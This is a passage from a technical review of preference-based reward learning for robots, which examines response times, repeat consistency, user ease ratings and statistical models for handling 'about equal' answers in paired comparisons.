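When the gap grows from 4 to 8, the choices hardly change, but the decision time halves. This fits the finding in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) that response times add information to choices mainly when preferences are strong. Times for gaps of 0 and 0.2 differ by only 0.3 per cent. A slow answer can suggest that a query is a near-tie, but it doesn't help identify which option is slightly better.

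Even in a forced choice, a person may reveal a near-tie by hesitating. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites findings that response times often correlate with the utility differences that models learn from choices alone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) learns a reward from both choices and response times, with a loss designed to keep small errors in the response-time model from biasing the reward.

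Response time is a weak signal of difficulty for any single answer, though. *Is ventromedial prefrontal cortex critical for behavior change without external reinforcement?* compared people who had damage to that brain region with healthy controls. Each participant made 300 choices between pairs of items. For each choice, the researchers ranked the items from the other 299 and checked whether the participant had picked the higher-ranked one. The controls did so 80.5 per cent of the time. The average response time was about 1.2 seconds, and the controls took 168 milliseconds longer when they picked the lower-ranked item than when they picked the higher-ranked one. The patients' figures were similar. In the controls, the correlation between response time and the measure of choice difficulty averaged −0.29, which accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in a person's response times.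 The negative sign presumably means that higher values stood for easier choices.

Response times can also depend on which answer people give. In an experiment from *Sequential effects in preference decision*, people judged items one at a time as preferred or not. For neutral items, "preferred" responses took 905 milliseconds on average and "non-preferred" ones 1,056. That difference of about 150 milliseconds is nearly as large as the slowdown on inconsistent choices, though that slowdown was measured with pairs rather than single items. A program that treats every delay as a sign of a small reward gap will therefore misinterpret some of them.

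*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* uses simulations to show how average response times also depend on the set of choice problems. If an experimenter includes many problems in which people strongly prefer A and few in which they strongly prefer B, choices of A will be faster on average, even though nothing about A itself makes people choose faster. Similarly, with active query selection, a labeller who slows down over a session may be tired, or the program may have started to select closer comparisons. Response times for video comparisons also need to be adjusted for the time people spend watching, which has nothing to do with how close the options are.

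### Repeat consistency and stated strength

A simpler test is to ask the same question twice. If a person picks the better option with probability p, and the two answers are independent, the chance that they match is

p² + (1 − p)²

For the kitchen robot's choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, p is 0.55, so two answers match 50.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as two coin flips. For the choice between 4 and 6 m/s, p is 0.88, and two answers match 79 per cent of the time.

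People can be inconsistent even in simple tasks. In *Common Visual Preference for Curved Contours in Humans and Great Apes*, 20 people chose between pairs of images, and when they saw the same pairs again, they picked the same image about 61 per cent of the time. If every pair had been equally hard, this would mean they chose their favourite about 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 in a logistic choice model. But the pairs surely differed in difficulty, and the study didn't vary the difference in value between the images, so the 61 per cent averages over an unknown mix of clear preferences and near-ties.

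Repeat consistency needs no reference reward, so it can be measured without deciding whether the simulator or the labeller is right. But people can be consistent for reasons unrelated to their preferences. Someone who always picks the left option will score 100 per cent if the options stay on the same sides, and someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it. Swapping the sides and leaving plenty of time between repeats helps with both problems. Measuring consistency also requires an extra question per pair, which is hard to justify during training but reasonable for a small sample of queries.

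In *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort*, participants rated everyday activities on several attributes and later chose between pairs of them. The researchers combined the ratings into three scores, including one for reward and one for effort. The difference between two activities on each score predicted how strongly a participant preferred one of them, even after controlling for the other two scores. This is what one would expect from a linear reward.

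Strength of preference differs from certainty. A person can be sure that one reach is slightly better than another, or can suspect that one is far better without having seen the clips properly. Ease ratings, in which people score how easy a choice was, differ from both. A designer should probably ask about strength to find near-ties and about certainty to find unreliable labels.

### Equal gaps, unequal difficulty

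All of this evidence supports the claim that people err more when the gap is small. The logistic model also assumes that nothing else affects how often they err, which the evidence doesn't show. The two labelling experiments can't test that assumption because they varied the gap without holding other factors fixed. Clips with nearly equal rewards may tend to look alike, so the labellers may have struggled either because they saw no difference or because they saw one but couldn't decide which clip was better.

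A proper test would hold the gap fixed and vary something else, such as whether the better option wins on every feature or only on some. It would need more data than either experiment collected. It would take about 290 labels in each group to detect a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent chance of finding the effect.

For the same gap in reward, there is good reason to expect more errors when the options involve a larger trade-off, because a slight change in how the owner weighs the advantages then shifts the gap more. Suppose an owner gives speed and clearance a weight of 1 each. In one query, the better reach is 1 unit faster and equally safe. In another, it is 5 units faster but passes 4 units closer to the wine glass. The gap is 1 in both, so the logistic model predicts that the owner will choose the better reach 73 per cent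 of the time in either query. Now let each weight vary independently by about 10 per cent from one moment to the next. This barely affects the first query, but it shifts the gap in the second by about 0.64 in either direction, which is enough on its own to reverse the owner's preference about 6 times in 100.

Clip length can have a similar effect. A gap of 100 points on dial-turn averages 2 points per step in a 50-step clip. In a 500-step clip, the same gap could be spread evenly at 0.2 points per step, which might be invisible at any given moment. It could also come from just ten steps in which one arm does everything right and the other does nothing, and the viewer might miss them because they last about a third of a second. The logistic model's prediction is the same in every case because the total gap is the same.

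People can give different answers about the same item depending on what they saw before it. In *Sequential effects in preference decision*, people were more likely to say they preferred a neutral item after seeing one they liked than after one they disliked. The previous item had no detectable effect on how long they took to answer, so response times would not have revealed the bias. The experiment used single items, and comparisons may be less vulnerable because both options follow the same item. But if a person watches two near-identical clips one after the other, the first could affect their judgment of the second, so it would be sensible to randomise the order.

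## How easy users say the choice was

Counting errors requires a reference reward, which researchers don't have for a real user's preferences. They can instead ask users to rate how easy a choice was, often on a seven-point scale. The rating takes a few seconds to collect and works with any user and any robot. But it measures how easy the choice felt, and users can feel sure of a bad answer.

### Thirty forced choices

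In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues collected ease ratings to test whether people notice the difference between information gain and volume removal. Fifteen people judged movements in two simulations. In Driver, a car shares a road with another vehicle, and the features are how closely it keeps to its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from the other car. In Tosser, a robot throws an object towards baskets, and the features are how far and how high the object flies, how many times it flips and how near a basket it lands. Twelve people judged the movements of a physical Fetch robot reaching for a target near an obstacle.

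Participants began by ranking the features, which the researchers described in plain language to encourage consistent answers. In each experiment they answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from volume removal and 15 from information gain, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each choice they rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). They also answered yes or no to whether they could tell the options apart.

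People rated the information gain questions as easier than the volume removal questions in all three experiments (p < 0.005 in each). Volume removal showed them several pairs they couldn't tell apart, which information gain mostly avoided. Bıyık and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in the number of such pairs for Driver (p < 0.05) and Tosser (p < 0.005), but not for Fetch.

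In the last test, for Driver and Tosser, the researchers found the best trajectory under the reward each method had learned and showed participants both. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the information gain trajectory suited them better, and on average they agreed (p < 0.05 in both simulations). The researchers skipped this test for the Fetch because optimising a trajectory for the arm would have taken too much computing.

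These participants had no "about equal" button. Someone who reported seeing no difference between two movements still had to pick one, and the program treated the pick as a preference. Bıyık and colleagues found that an "about equal" option reduces wrong answers and speeds up learning, but those results come only from simulated users, who press the button exactly as often as the learner's formula predicts. The user study shows that people notice bad questions, but it provides no evidence about how often they would press the button or what they would mean by it.

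The paper shows the average ease ratings only in a chart, without an effect size, so it's hard to tell how large the difference was. The statistical test also treats every rating as independent, even though each participant rated questions from both methods. If people differ only in how generous their ratings are, this makes the test too cautious, because a generous rater raises both averages equally. But if some people care much more than others about which method picks the questions, it makes the result look more certain than it is.

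A few very hard questions could also account for most of the difference. For example, suppose people give a 1 to any pair they can't tell apart and a 6 to every other pair. If 3 of volume removal's 15 pairs are indistinguishable, its average rating is 5, while information gain, with no such pairs, averages 6. Filtering out near-identical pairs would close that gap without changing the selection rule. The yes/no answers could be used to check this by comparing ratings for only the questions on which people could see a difference.

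### Clear questions, no visible progress

A user can find every question clear and still feel that the robot isn't learning anything. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* that choosing questions by information gain has this effect. Their extended version, *Improving through Interaction* (2025), explains the cause more fully. This method favors options that the program can't rank because they have about the same reward under its current estimate. As the estimate approaches the user's true taste, these options become increasingly mediocre by the user's standards.

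In the kitchen robot example, scores for speed and clearance range from −1 to 1. The program estimates a weight of 1 for both features, while the owner's true weights are 1.1 for speed and 0.9 for clearance.

| Reach | Speed | Clearance | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and risky | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Slow and safe | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Fast and safe | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

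The program shows the owner the fast, risky reach and the slow, safe one. It doesn't show the excellent third reach, because it can already predict that the owner would prefer it. So the owner sees only middling movements, however good the estimate gets. In Dennler and colleagues' simulations with 8, 16 and 32 features, the options chosen by information gain had an average reward within 0.003 of zero, on a scale from −1 to 1.

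Dennler and colleagues describe such options as easy to rank because they look different from each other. The example suggests that options can look different and still be hard to rank. The owner can see at once that the two reaches differ, but the reward gap is only 0.4, so the owner would pick the better one about 60 times in 100. The owner would answer yes to "Can you tell the difference?" but might still give the comparison a low ease rating.

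Their alternative starts from CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a general search method that doesn't need a formula for the goal. It keeps a bell-shaped distribution over candidate behaviours, draws a few, asks the user to rank them and moves the distribution towards the ones that ranked highest. The options improve from round to round, but they also start to look alike because the distribution narrows. The new method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidates from the distribution, sorts them into as many clusters as there are options to show, and shows the centre of each cluster. Clustering approximates picking the most informative set, with less computation. The options should then be good and easy to tell apart. In the same simulations their average reward was 0.75, 0.67 and 0.53, against 0.69, 0.60 and 0.45 for plain CMA-ES.

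Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 tried all three methods on two robots: an arm that handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and Blossom, a small tabletop robot that moved its head to express happiness, sadness or anger. In each round, participants ranked three movements. After five minutes with each method, they rated it from 0 to 8 for ease of use and for how much the robot seemed to adapt to them. Once they had used all three methods on a robot, they ranked the methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best). Both papers report on the same 14 people, so their results count as a single sample.

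| Method | Ease of use | Perceived adaptation | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |

Users rated CMA-ES-IG easier to use than CMA-ES (p = 0.016), with average ratings a little over half a standard deviation apart (Hedges' g = 0.56). They also thought it adapted better than information gain, by a somewhat smaller margin (g = 0.41, p = 0.009). Their overall rankings favored CMA-ES-IG much more strongly, with effect sizes of 1.26 over CMA-ES and 1.75 over information gain.

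Users' ratings of how easy the options were to rank didn't differ significantly between CMA-ES-IG and information gain. Dennler and colleagues take this to suggest that ease depends mainly on how different the options look, but 14 participants are too few to support that. The average ratings differ by 0.37, with margins of 0.28 and 0.24 that appear to be standard errors. A paired comparison of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the average difference between each person's two ratings is at least about 0.8 times the standard deviation of those differences. A moderate advantage for either method could easily have gone undetected.

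Ease didn't decide which method people liked best. They ranked information gain last on average, below CMA-ES, even though they found CMA-ES harder to use. Yet information gain may well have learned the most, which would be a problem for judging methods by users' opinions. It recovered simulated users' preferences more accurately than CMA-ES-IG in tests with four and eight features, and the real robots used four and six. Dennler and colleagues could not check this with real people, whose true rewards were unknown.

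Their ease score also covers more than the difficulty of choosing. It averages ratings of four statements, including "I find the robot easy to teach" and one that it is easy to make the robot behave as the user wants. A person who ranks the options easily but sees no improvement in the robot should disagree with the second statement. The four ratings were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this, was 0.89), so the score can't distinguish the effect of clear questions from that of visible progress.

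### Different movements under the same rule

Selecting questions by information gain is limited by the movements available to choose from. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this selection rule but changes how the movements are generated. It draws several sets of weights from its current distribution, keeps the ones that differ most and plans the best trajectory for each. Each option is therefore sensible if the weights behind it match the user's preferences. *CRED* also redesigns the scene. For a delivery robot, it might turn a paved street into grass in the simulation so that two sets of weights lead to visibly different routes.

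Twenty-five people from a university campus compared CRED with two alternatives on two tasks, answering six questions per task. In one task a robot carried coffee across a cluttered table, and in the other it delivered food through a street network. The first alternative also picks pairs by information gain, but from random movements in random scenes. The second plans for the average of the candidate rewards and adds random deviations for variety.

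Tung and colleagues told participants to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. They also mentioned that routes over grass might use more energy. These instructions gave the researchers a reference reward, which the 2019 study lacked. After each method, participants rated the ease statement from the 2019 study and filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about workload, including mental demand, effort and frustration. The table gives medians. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned reward and the reference.

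| Method | Ease (1–7) | Workload | Accuracy, table | Accuracy, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 6.0 | 1.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Average reward with deviations | 5.0 | 2.33 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Information gain over random movements | 4.5 | 2.67 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

CRED did best on every measure. After a correction for multiple comparisons, all of its leads remained statistically significant except its lead in accuracy over random movements on the table task. The paper gives no effect sizes, but the middle half of the ease ratings spanned 1.75 points for CRED, 2 for the average reward and 3.75 for random movements. The ends of the scale are only six points apart, so people disagreed widely about how hard the questions with random movements were.

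In the 2019 study, information gain produced easier questions than volume removal, but here it has the lowest median ease rating. The two results are compatible because volume removal actively selects near-ties, and both methods in the 2019 study chose from the same kind of movements. Tung and colleagues note that their random movements don't have to reach the goal and that people found them harder to interpret. The choice model can't account for this problem because it estimates difficulty from the reward gap alone.

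The table also shows that easier questions don't always teach the program more. People rated the average-reward questions half a point easier than the random movements, yet the program learned less from them in both tasks. The paper reports no test of that difference in ease, so it could be due to chance. The pattern would still make sense, because in simulation the average-reward method stopped producing informative questions after about eight rounds, and a program can learn little from uninformative questions even if people answer every one correctly.

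The delivery task provides some indirect evidence that confusing questions reduce accuracy. Information gain over random movements did about as well as CRED with simulated users, who read the features of a route exactly. With real people, it scored well below CRED, 0.57 to 0.78, plausibly because they found the routes hard to read. However, the simulations ran for more questions than the user study, so the gap may instead reflect an early lead for CRED.

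Giving participants a preference to apply also changes what their ease ratings measure. A participant told to keep coffee away from a laptop only needs to see which path crosses the laptop. Someone weighing speed against safety in their own kitchen can see how the paths differ and still not know which they prefer. CRED's questions may make that choice easier too, but this study can't show whether they do.

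### The burden of a whole session

Ratings of a whole method can reflect things unrelated to the comparisons. In a separate experiment in their 2020 paper, Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people train a Fetch robot, once with only demonstrations and once with demonstrations plus preference queries generated by volume removal. People gave demonstrations by steering the robot's arm, which many found difficult. Participants thought the robot did the task better with the combined training and preferred that system for future use, but they didn't rate it as significantly easier (p = 0.297). Several complained about the wait of roughly 45 seconds while the program generated each question. One had trouble understanding the comparison questions.

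A faster program would probably have raised those ratings even with the same questions. Waiting time is less likely to explain the CMA-ES-IG results, because every method in that study chose its options in under a second.

The number of questions also matters, especially for people who tire easily. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. Participants watched videos of a robot preparing a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen, so that the researchers could learn how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how much distance it should keep. Each person expressed their preferences through a questionnaire with fixed options, comparisons of pairs and comments in their own words, in an order that varied between people.

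The comparison method required comparing every possible pair of options, which takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons for m options, or 153 for the 18 options here. Asking about every pair avoids assuming that preferences are transitive, so the method can capture the preferences of someone who likes a fast robot and likes a silent one but finds a fast, silent robot alarming. To prevent extreme fatigue, the researchers stopped the comparisons after 30 minutes, when people had completed about 41 of the 153.

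That is about 44 seconds per comparison, and at that pace the full set would have taken nearly two hours. The questionnaire took just over four minutes on average and the comments just over six. On every part of the NASA-TLX, people also reported a higher workload for the comparisons than for the comments.

The number of comparisons completed differed by only two among people with very different impairments. If hard decisions had taken up most of the time, some people would probably have completed many more than others. It seems more likely that participants spent most of the time watching videos. In that case, the study measures the burden of a long session much better than the difficulty of individual choices, and participants gave no ratings of single comparisons that could separate the two.

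Shankar and colleagues conclude that natural language significantly reduces workload, but they report no test statistics or effect sizes for the questionnaire scores. With ten participants, one person can change the results. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for spoken or written comments than for the questionnaire, but this order reversed when the researchers excluded one participant, who was already exhausted from the comparisons when starting the comments. The main conclusion is still believable because the gap between 6 minutes and 30 is large.

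They also argue that active query selection would still be too demanding for these users, but their experiment didn't test that. Each method in the 2019 study asked 15 questions, which would take 11 minutes at 44 seconds each. That could still be too long for someone with severe fatigue, but it's a tenth of the time needed for all 153 comparisons. The study also doesn't show which approach learned people's preferences best, because the researchers couldn't build complete policies from the unfinished comparisons.

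### From ease to error

None of these studies tested, question by question, whether a low ease rating predicts a wrong answer, which a designer who wants better labels needs to know. Bıyık and colleagues had a rating for each choice but no reference reward for real people. Tung and colleagues had a reference reward but only one rating for several questions. In the 2019 work, the evidence on errors comes from simulated users and the evidence on ease from real ones, so the claim that people make fewer mistakes on questions they find easier is an inference from one group to the other.

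If someone says they can't see a difference between two options, their forced answer is probably a guess. But a person may find a question easy because they judge it by something the reward has no feature for, such as how the elbow swings. They might quickly pick the more graceful reach and rate the choice 7 for ease, and the program would still misinterpret their answer. Someone who doesn't care which reach they get might also give a 7, because there was nothing to decide, or a 1, because nothing favoured either option.

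The learned behaviour in the 2019 study doesn't isolate the effect of ease either. People preferred the trajectory that came from information gain, but they probably would have done so even if they had answered every question without error. Volume removal uses some of its questions on near-identical pairs, so it would still have learned less from the same number. To isolate the effect of ease, an experimenter would have to make the same questions easier or harder, for example by playing two clips side by side for half of the participants and one after the other for the rest. The options and their rewards would stay the same, so any change in accuracy would come from the presentation.

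Asking questions twice would also help test whether ease ratings track reliability. Under the logistic model, people give the same answer both times 79 per cent of the time when the reward gap is 2, and 61 per cent of the time when it is 1. If questions rated easy and hard differed by about that much, detecting the difference would take about 100 repeated questions in each group, and somewhat more because answers from the same person aren't independent. Fifteen people answering 30 questions each already produce 450 answers, so adding the repeats would require longer sessions but not many more participants.

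Longer sessions could also show whether people find information gain's questions harder as the program learns their preferences. In theory, even information gain ends up asking about near-ties once the program has nearly finished learning, but all of the ease ratings come from sessions that were probably too short for this to show up. Users answered 15 questions per method in the 2019 study and six per task in the CRED study. In the CMA-ES-IG study, each ranking required watching three nine-second handovers, so users could complete at most 11 rankings in five minutes.

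High ease ratings can be a bad sign. Once the kitchen robot has narrowed the owner's ideal speed to 7.9 or 8.1 m/s, it could ask whether they prefer 1 m/s or 8 m/s. Almost anyone with that taste would pick 8 immediately and rate the question 7 for ease. But the owner would give that answer more than 99% of the time under either remaining candidate, so the robot learns almost nothing. Tuning a selection rule to maximize ease ratings would lead to questions like this one.

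Bıyık and colleagues suggest that designers may sometimes want easier questions than information gain alone would select. One of their proposals is a penalty that is smallest when the options differ a lot in one feature and little in the others, because such questions may be easier for people to interpret. They tested the penalty only on simulated users, which have no difficulty interpreting questions.

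Easy questions can also give users the wrong idea about the robot. Bıyık and colleagues' 2020 paper cites later work by Habibian and colleagues, who found that questions chosen by information gain may be easy to answer and still lead people to think the robot hasn't understood what it has learned. Dennler and colleagues' participants, who ranked information gain last, may have had the same impression. Showing what the robot has learned alongside the question might correct this. Dennler and colleagues' interface partly did so with a button that let people watch the predicted best movement at any time, but participants still gave information gain the lowest score for adaptation.

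## What an "about equal" answer tells the learner

The plain logistic formula does not allow for an "about equal" answer, so a designer who wants to use such answers has to extend it. Statisticians who study paired comparisons met this problem long before roboticists did. Agresti (1992) gives the example of wine-tasters who compare brands of chardonnay two at a time and sometimes have no preference. Two extensions from that period are still in use.

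### A threshold with noise

Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot perceives the reward gap with some random error. They pick A if the perceived gap is above δ, pick B if it is below −δ, and press "about equal" if it falls in between. This is Luce's semiorder with noise added. If the error follows the logistic distribution, the three answers have these probabilities, where the gap is R(A) − R(B):

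P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − gap))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + gap))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The third line is 1 minus the first two. When δ is 0, the third line is also 0, and the model reduces to the ordinary logistic model. The parameter δ is the gap at which the owner picks the better option half the time.

Bıyık and colleagues use these formulas in their 2019 paper. They build on Krishnan (1977), in *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models*, who added a "minimum perceivable difference" to the logistic model of choice. Rao and Kupper had published the same model ten years earlier in a different notation. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, write their version as

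P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + θ × exp(R(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(A)) gives 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−gap)), which matches the first formula when θ = e^δ. The threshold δ is therefore the natural logarithm of Rao and Kupper's parameter θ. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) describes that logarithm as a judge's inability to discriminate between two items.

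With δ = 1 and a gap of 0, the owner picks A with probability 0.27, picks B with probability 0.27 and presses "about equal" with probability 0.46. At a gap of 2, these probabilities are 0.73, 0.05 and 0.22. An "about equal" answer is about twice as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 2, so it roughly doubles the odds of a gap of 0 relative to a gap of 2. A stated preference for A is much stronger evidence about direction, because it is about 15 times as likely (0.73 / 0.05) at a gap of +2 as at a gap of −2.

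A tie provides no evidence about which option the owner prefers, because the formula gives it the same probability at +2 and −2. For example, the robot has narrowed the owner's ideal speed to 8 or 2 m/s and asks them to compare 4 and 6 m/s. If the owner picks 6, the probability that their ideal is 8 rises from 0.50 to 0.94, but if they answer "about equal", it stays at 0.50. The same tie would help a robot find out whether the owner cares about speed at all.

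With δ = 1, the formula predicts that an owner who watches the same clip twice will state a preference 54 times in 100. That looks wrong, because real users would surely press "about equal" nearly every time. To get ties on 95 per cent of identical pairs, δ has to be about 3.7, but then the owner picks the better option only half the time at a reward gap of 3.7. Unless the designer also rescales the rewards, the model can't represent people who nearly always recognise identical clips but readily state a preference when the clips differ.

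### Davidson's alternative

In 1970, Roger Davidson proposed a model with no explicit threshold. It makes a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities:

P(about equal) = ν × √(P(A) × P(B))

In Davidson's model, the parameter ν sets how readily the person declares a tie. With ν = 1.72, the model gives the same tie probability at a gap of 0 as the threshold model with δ = 1, but the two differ at larger gaps. *Paired comparisons with ties* mentions an application to pain relief, in which people compared four local anaesthetic creams, two of them placebos.

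| Gap | Threshold model: A, B, tie | Davidson's model: A, B, tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.46 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.73, 0.05, 0.22 | 0.57, 0.08, 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.95, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.01, 0.19 |

In Davidson's model, a person still declares a tie about one time in five when the reward gap is 4. A tie is therefore weaker evidence of a small gap, and favours a gap of 0 over a gap of 2 by only about 1.3 to 1. A designer with a reference reward could choose between the models by counting ties on pairs where that reward gives a large gap.

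The models also predict different odds for the preferences people do state. In Davidson's model, the odds of A over B among stated preferences are exactly e^gap, as in the plain logistic model. At a gap of 2, that is 7.4 to 1. In the threshold model it is 15 to 1, because people answer "about equal" in most of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen wrongly. Whether a program can safely discard ties therefore depends on which model better describes people's answers.

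### A side or a band

Each possible taste can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the weight on speed along one axis and the weight on clearance along the other. If the reward is linear, the tastes that make the two options exactly equal lie on a straight line through the origin. With three features they lie on a plane, and with more features they lie on its higher-dimensional equivalent.

A stated preference makes the tastes on one side of that line more likely, while an "about equal" answer makes the tastes near the line more likely, on both sides. These tastes form a band that runs from a gap of −δ to a gap of +δ. The chance of a tie falls gradually with distance from the line. With δ = 1, it is 0.46 on the line, 0.38 at the edges of the band and 0.22 twice as far out.

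The width of the band depends on the query. In the kitchen, 4.9 and 5.1 m/s differ by 0.2. If speed is the only feature and δ is 1, the band contains every weight between −5 and 5, so an "about equal" answer rules out very little. Suppose the choice is instead between a reach that is 3 units faster and one with 3 units more clearance from the wine glass. The gap is then 3 times the difference between the two weights, so the band contains only weights on speed and clearance that differ by at most 1/3. From an "about equal" answer to this query, the learner can infer that the person values a unit of speed about as much as a unit of clearance.

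The program needs at least two preferences, one from each direction, to enclose what a single tie encloses. This is the best argument for keeping ties, but it holds only if the owner pressed the button because the advantages actually cancelled out.

### Guess, discard, split or model

A designer can force a guess, discard the tie, record it as half a preference for each option, or fit a choice model that includes ties. To compare these treatments, suppose the owner follows the threshold model with δ = 1 and answers the same kind of query so many times that chance doesn't affect the result. The table shows the gap the program learns under each treatment. The first three rows assume it uses the plain logistic formula.

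| Treatment | True gap 0.2 | True gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced guess, by coin flip | 0.16 | 1.67 |
| Tie labelled one half | 0.16 | 1.67 |
| Tie discarded | 0.29 | 2.74 |
| Threshold model, correct δ | 0.20 | 2.00 |

The first row follows from a theorem by Liu and colleagues. They assume that people who would have declared a tie are equally likely to pick either option. The share of labels for A is then P(A) plus half of P(about equal), and a logistic model fitted to those labels underestimates every gap. The underestimate never exceeds log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.43 for δ = 1. Small gaps shrink proportionally more, with a gap of 0.2 shrinking by 21 per cent and a gap of 6 by 7 per cent.

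The theorem treats each pair separately, so the gaps it gives can be inconsistent when pairs share options. Suppose A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, so A beats C by 4. The theorem gives learned gaps of 1.67, 1.67 and 3.58, but the first two add up to 3.34. No reward function can produce all three gaps, so the program has to fit a compromise.

Whether forced guesses do any harm depends on how people guess. The coin flip is an assumption, and someone who can't honestly call one reach better may still have a faint hunch. If they follow it, they pick A whenever the perceived gap is above zero, which is exactly the plain logistic model and adds no bias. In the earlier example, the robot asks about 4 against 6 m/s to tell an ideal of 8 from an ideal of 2. A forced choice there provides 0.37 bits on average if the owner flips coins and 0.47 if they follow hunches. The "about equal" button raises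 this only slightly, to 0.52, because a stated preference is then more trustworthy.

Labelling a tie as one half is common in reinforcement learning from preferences. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, trace the practice to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. The program adds half of the loss for "A is better" to half of the loss for "B is better". Averaged over many answers, this has the same effect as labelling each tie by coin flip, so it shrinks the learned gaps between options by the same amount. But it adds less noise, because each tie gets the average of the two labels instead of a random one.

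The coffee drinker's 400 ties mislead a program that treats each one as strict equality. Half-labels do less harm because they penalise a small gap only slightly. Spreading a total gap of 4 over the 400 pairs raises the loss by only 0.005, so a single preference for the first cup over the last easily outweighs it. For δ = 1, a program that uses half-labels makes a larger error in interpreting the stated preferences. It treats each one as evidence of 7.4 to 1 for a gap of +2 over a gap of −2, when the true ratio is 15 to 1.

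Discarding ties assumes that the remaining preferences follow the logistic formula. They do for a person who fits Davidson's model, so the program estimates a true gap of 2 as 2.00, whereas forced coin flips would reduce the estimate to 1.07. For a person with a threshold, the remaining answers are more decisive than the formula predicts, and the program overestimates the gaps. Discarding a tie also wastes the question. In active query selection, it leaves the program's distribution over rewards unchanged, so the same query still has the highest score and comes up again. When Bıyık and colleagues tested discarding, they had to delete each tied query from the pool to prevent this.

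A threshold model avoids these biases if people behave as it assumes, with logistic noise, a single δ for all queries, and ties that come from small gaps. *Implications of thresholds in discrete choice modelling* reports, from both synthetic and real data, that when people do have thresholds, models that omit them are biased and may predict badly.

### Simulated users with the button

The most direct comparison comes from 2019 simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, who ran four tasks with and without an "about equal" option, using δ = 1. The option reduced the number of wrong answers and helped the learner approach the true weights faster, whether the queries were chosen by information gain or volume removal. It also sped up learning when they repeated the driving, tossing and control tasks with a search over all possible movements instead of a fixed pool of queries.

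The fall in wrong answers follows partly from the formula itself. For any given query, the formula with δ = 1 assigns a lower probability to the worse option than the plain logistic formula does (0.05 instead of 0.12 at a gap of 2), because some wrong answers become ties. The faster learning is the more interesting result. It doesn't follow automatically, since ties also replace many correct answers. The comparison was also fairly favorable to forced choice, because the simulated users without an "about equal" button followed the logistic formula, so they still leaned toward the better option on close queries instead of picking at random.

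Fewer mistakes could explain the faster learning, or the "about equal" answers themselves could contain useful information. To separate the two, Bıyık and colleagues compared a learner that used these answers with one that ignored them. Users had the button in both cases, so both learners benefited from the fall in wrong answers. Using the "about equal" answers gave better results in the driving, tossing and robot arm tasks, but made very little difference in the abstract control problem. The paper doesn't explain the exception.

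These users pressed the "about equal" button often. The researchers scaled every feature to have a variance of 1 and gave the weight vector a length of 1. If the features were independent and roughly normal, the difference in reward between two random movements would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and about a third of the answers to random queries would be ties. A real user who pressed the button on one query in twenty would give the learner far fewer ties to learn from.

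The learner was also given the exact threshold, δ. In a further test, each simulated user had a different threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 2, and the learner had to estimate it along with the weights, given only that it couldn't be negative. Results were best when the learner was given δ, but queries with the button beat queries without it even when δ had to be estimated. So the advantage doesn't depend on guessing the threshold correctly beforehand, provided the answers come from a threshold model.

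Bıyık and colleagues add that the button improves volume removal because two identical movements are no longer its best possible query. That is true at their threshold of δ = 1, but not at every threshold. With three answers, volume removal gives its top score of 0.667 to a query whose answers are all equally likely on average. At δ = 1, an identical pair produces too many ties to reach that score and gets 0.642. At δ = 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), it produces each answer exactly a third of the time, so it is again a best query. Below that value, no query produces enough ties to reach the top score, and the identical pair comes closest. Volume removal remains a poor rule even at δ = 1. The question "2 or 8 m/s?", which almost settles the owner's ideal speed, scores only 0.51 because almost nobody would call it a tie.

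### What a tie withholds

With a tie, the learner may also miss a correct preference that the user could have given. Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, measured something close to this. In the deck-of-cards method, a person sorts a few options into levels from worst to best, with equal-seeming options in the same level, and puts blank cards between the levels to show how far apart they are. The choice model is related to the threshold model, in that the number of cards depends on which of several thresholds the perceived gap exceeds.

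This model doesn't assign a probability to ties. The program averages the features of the options that share a level and learns only from the gaps between levels. Three options on separate levels provide two gaps, and each tie removes one. The study therefore tests discarding ties, with the small difference that tied options still help define their level.

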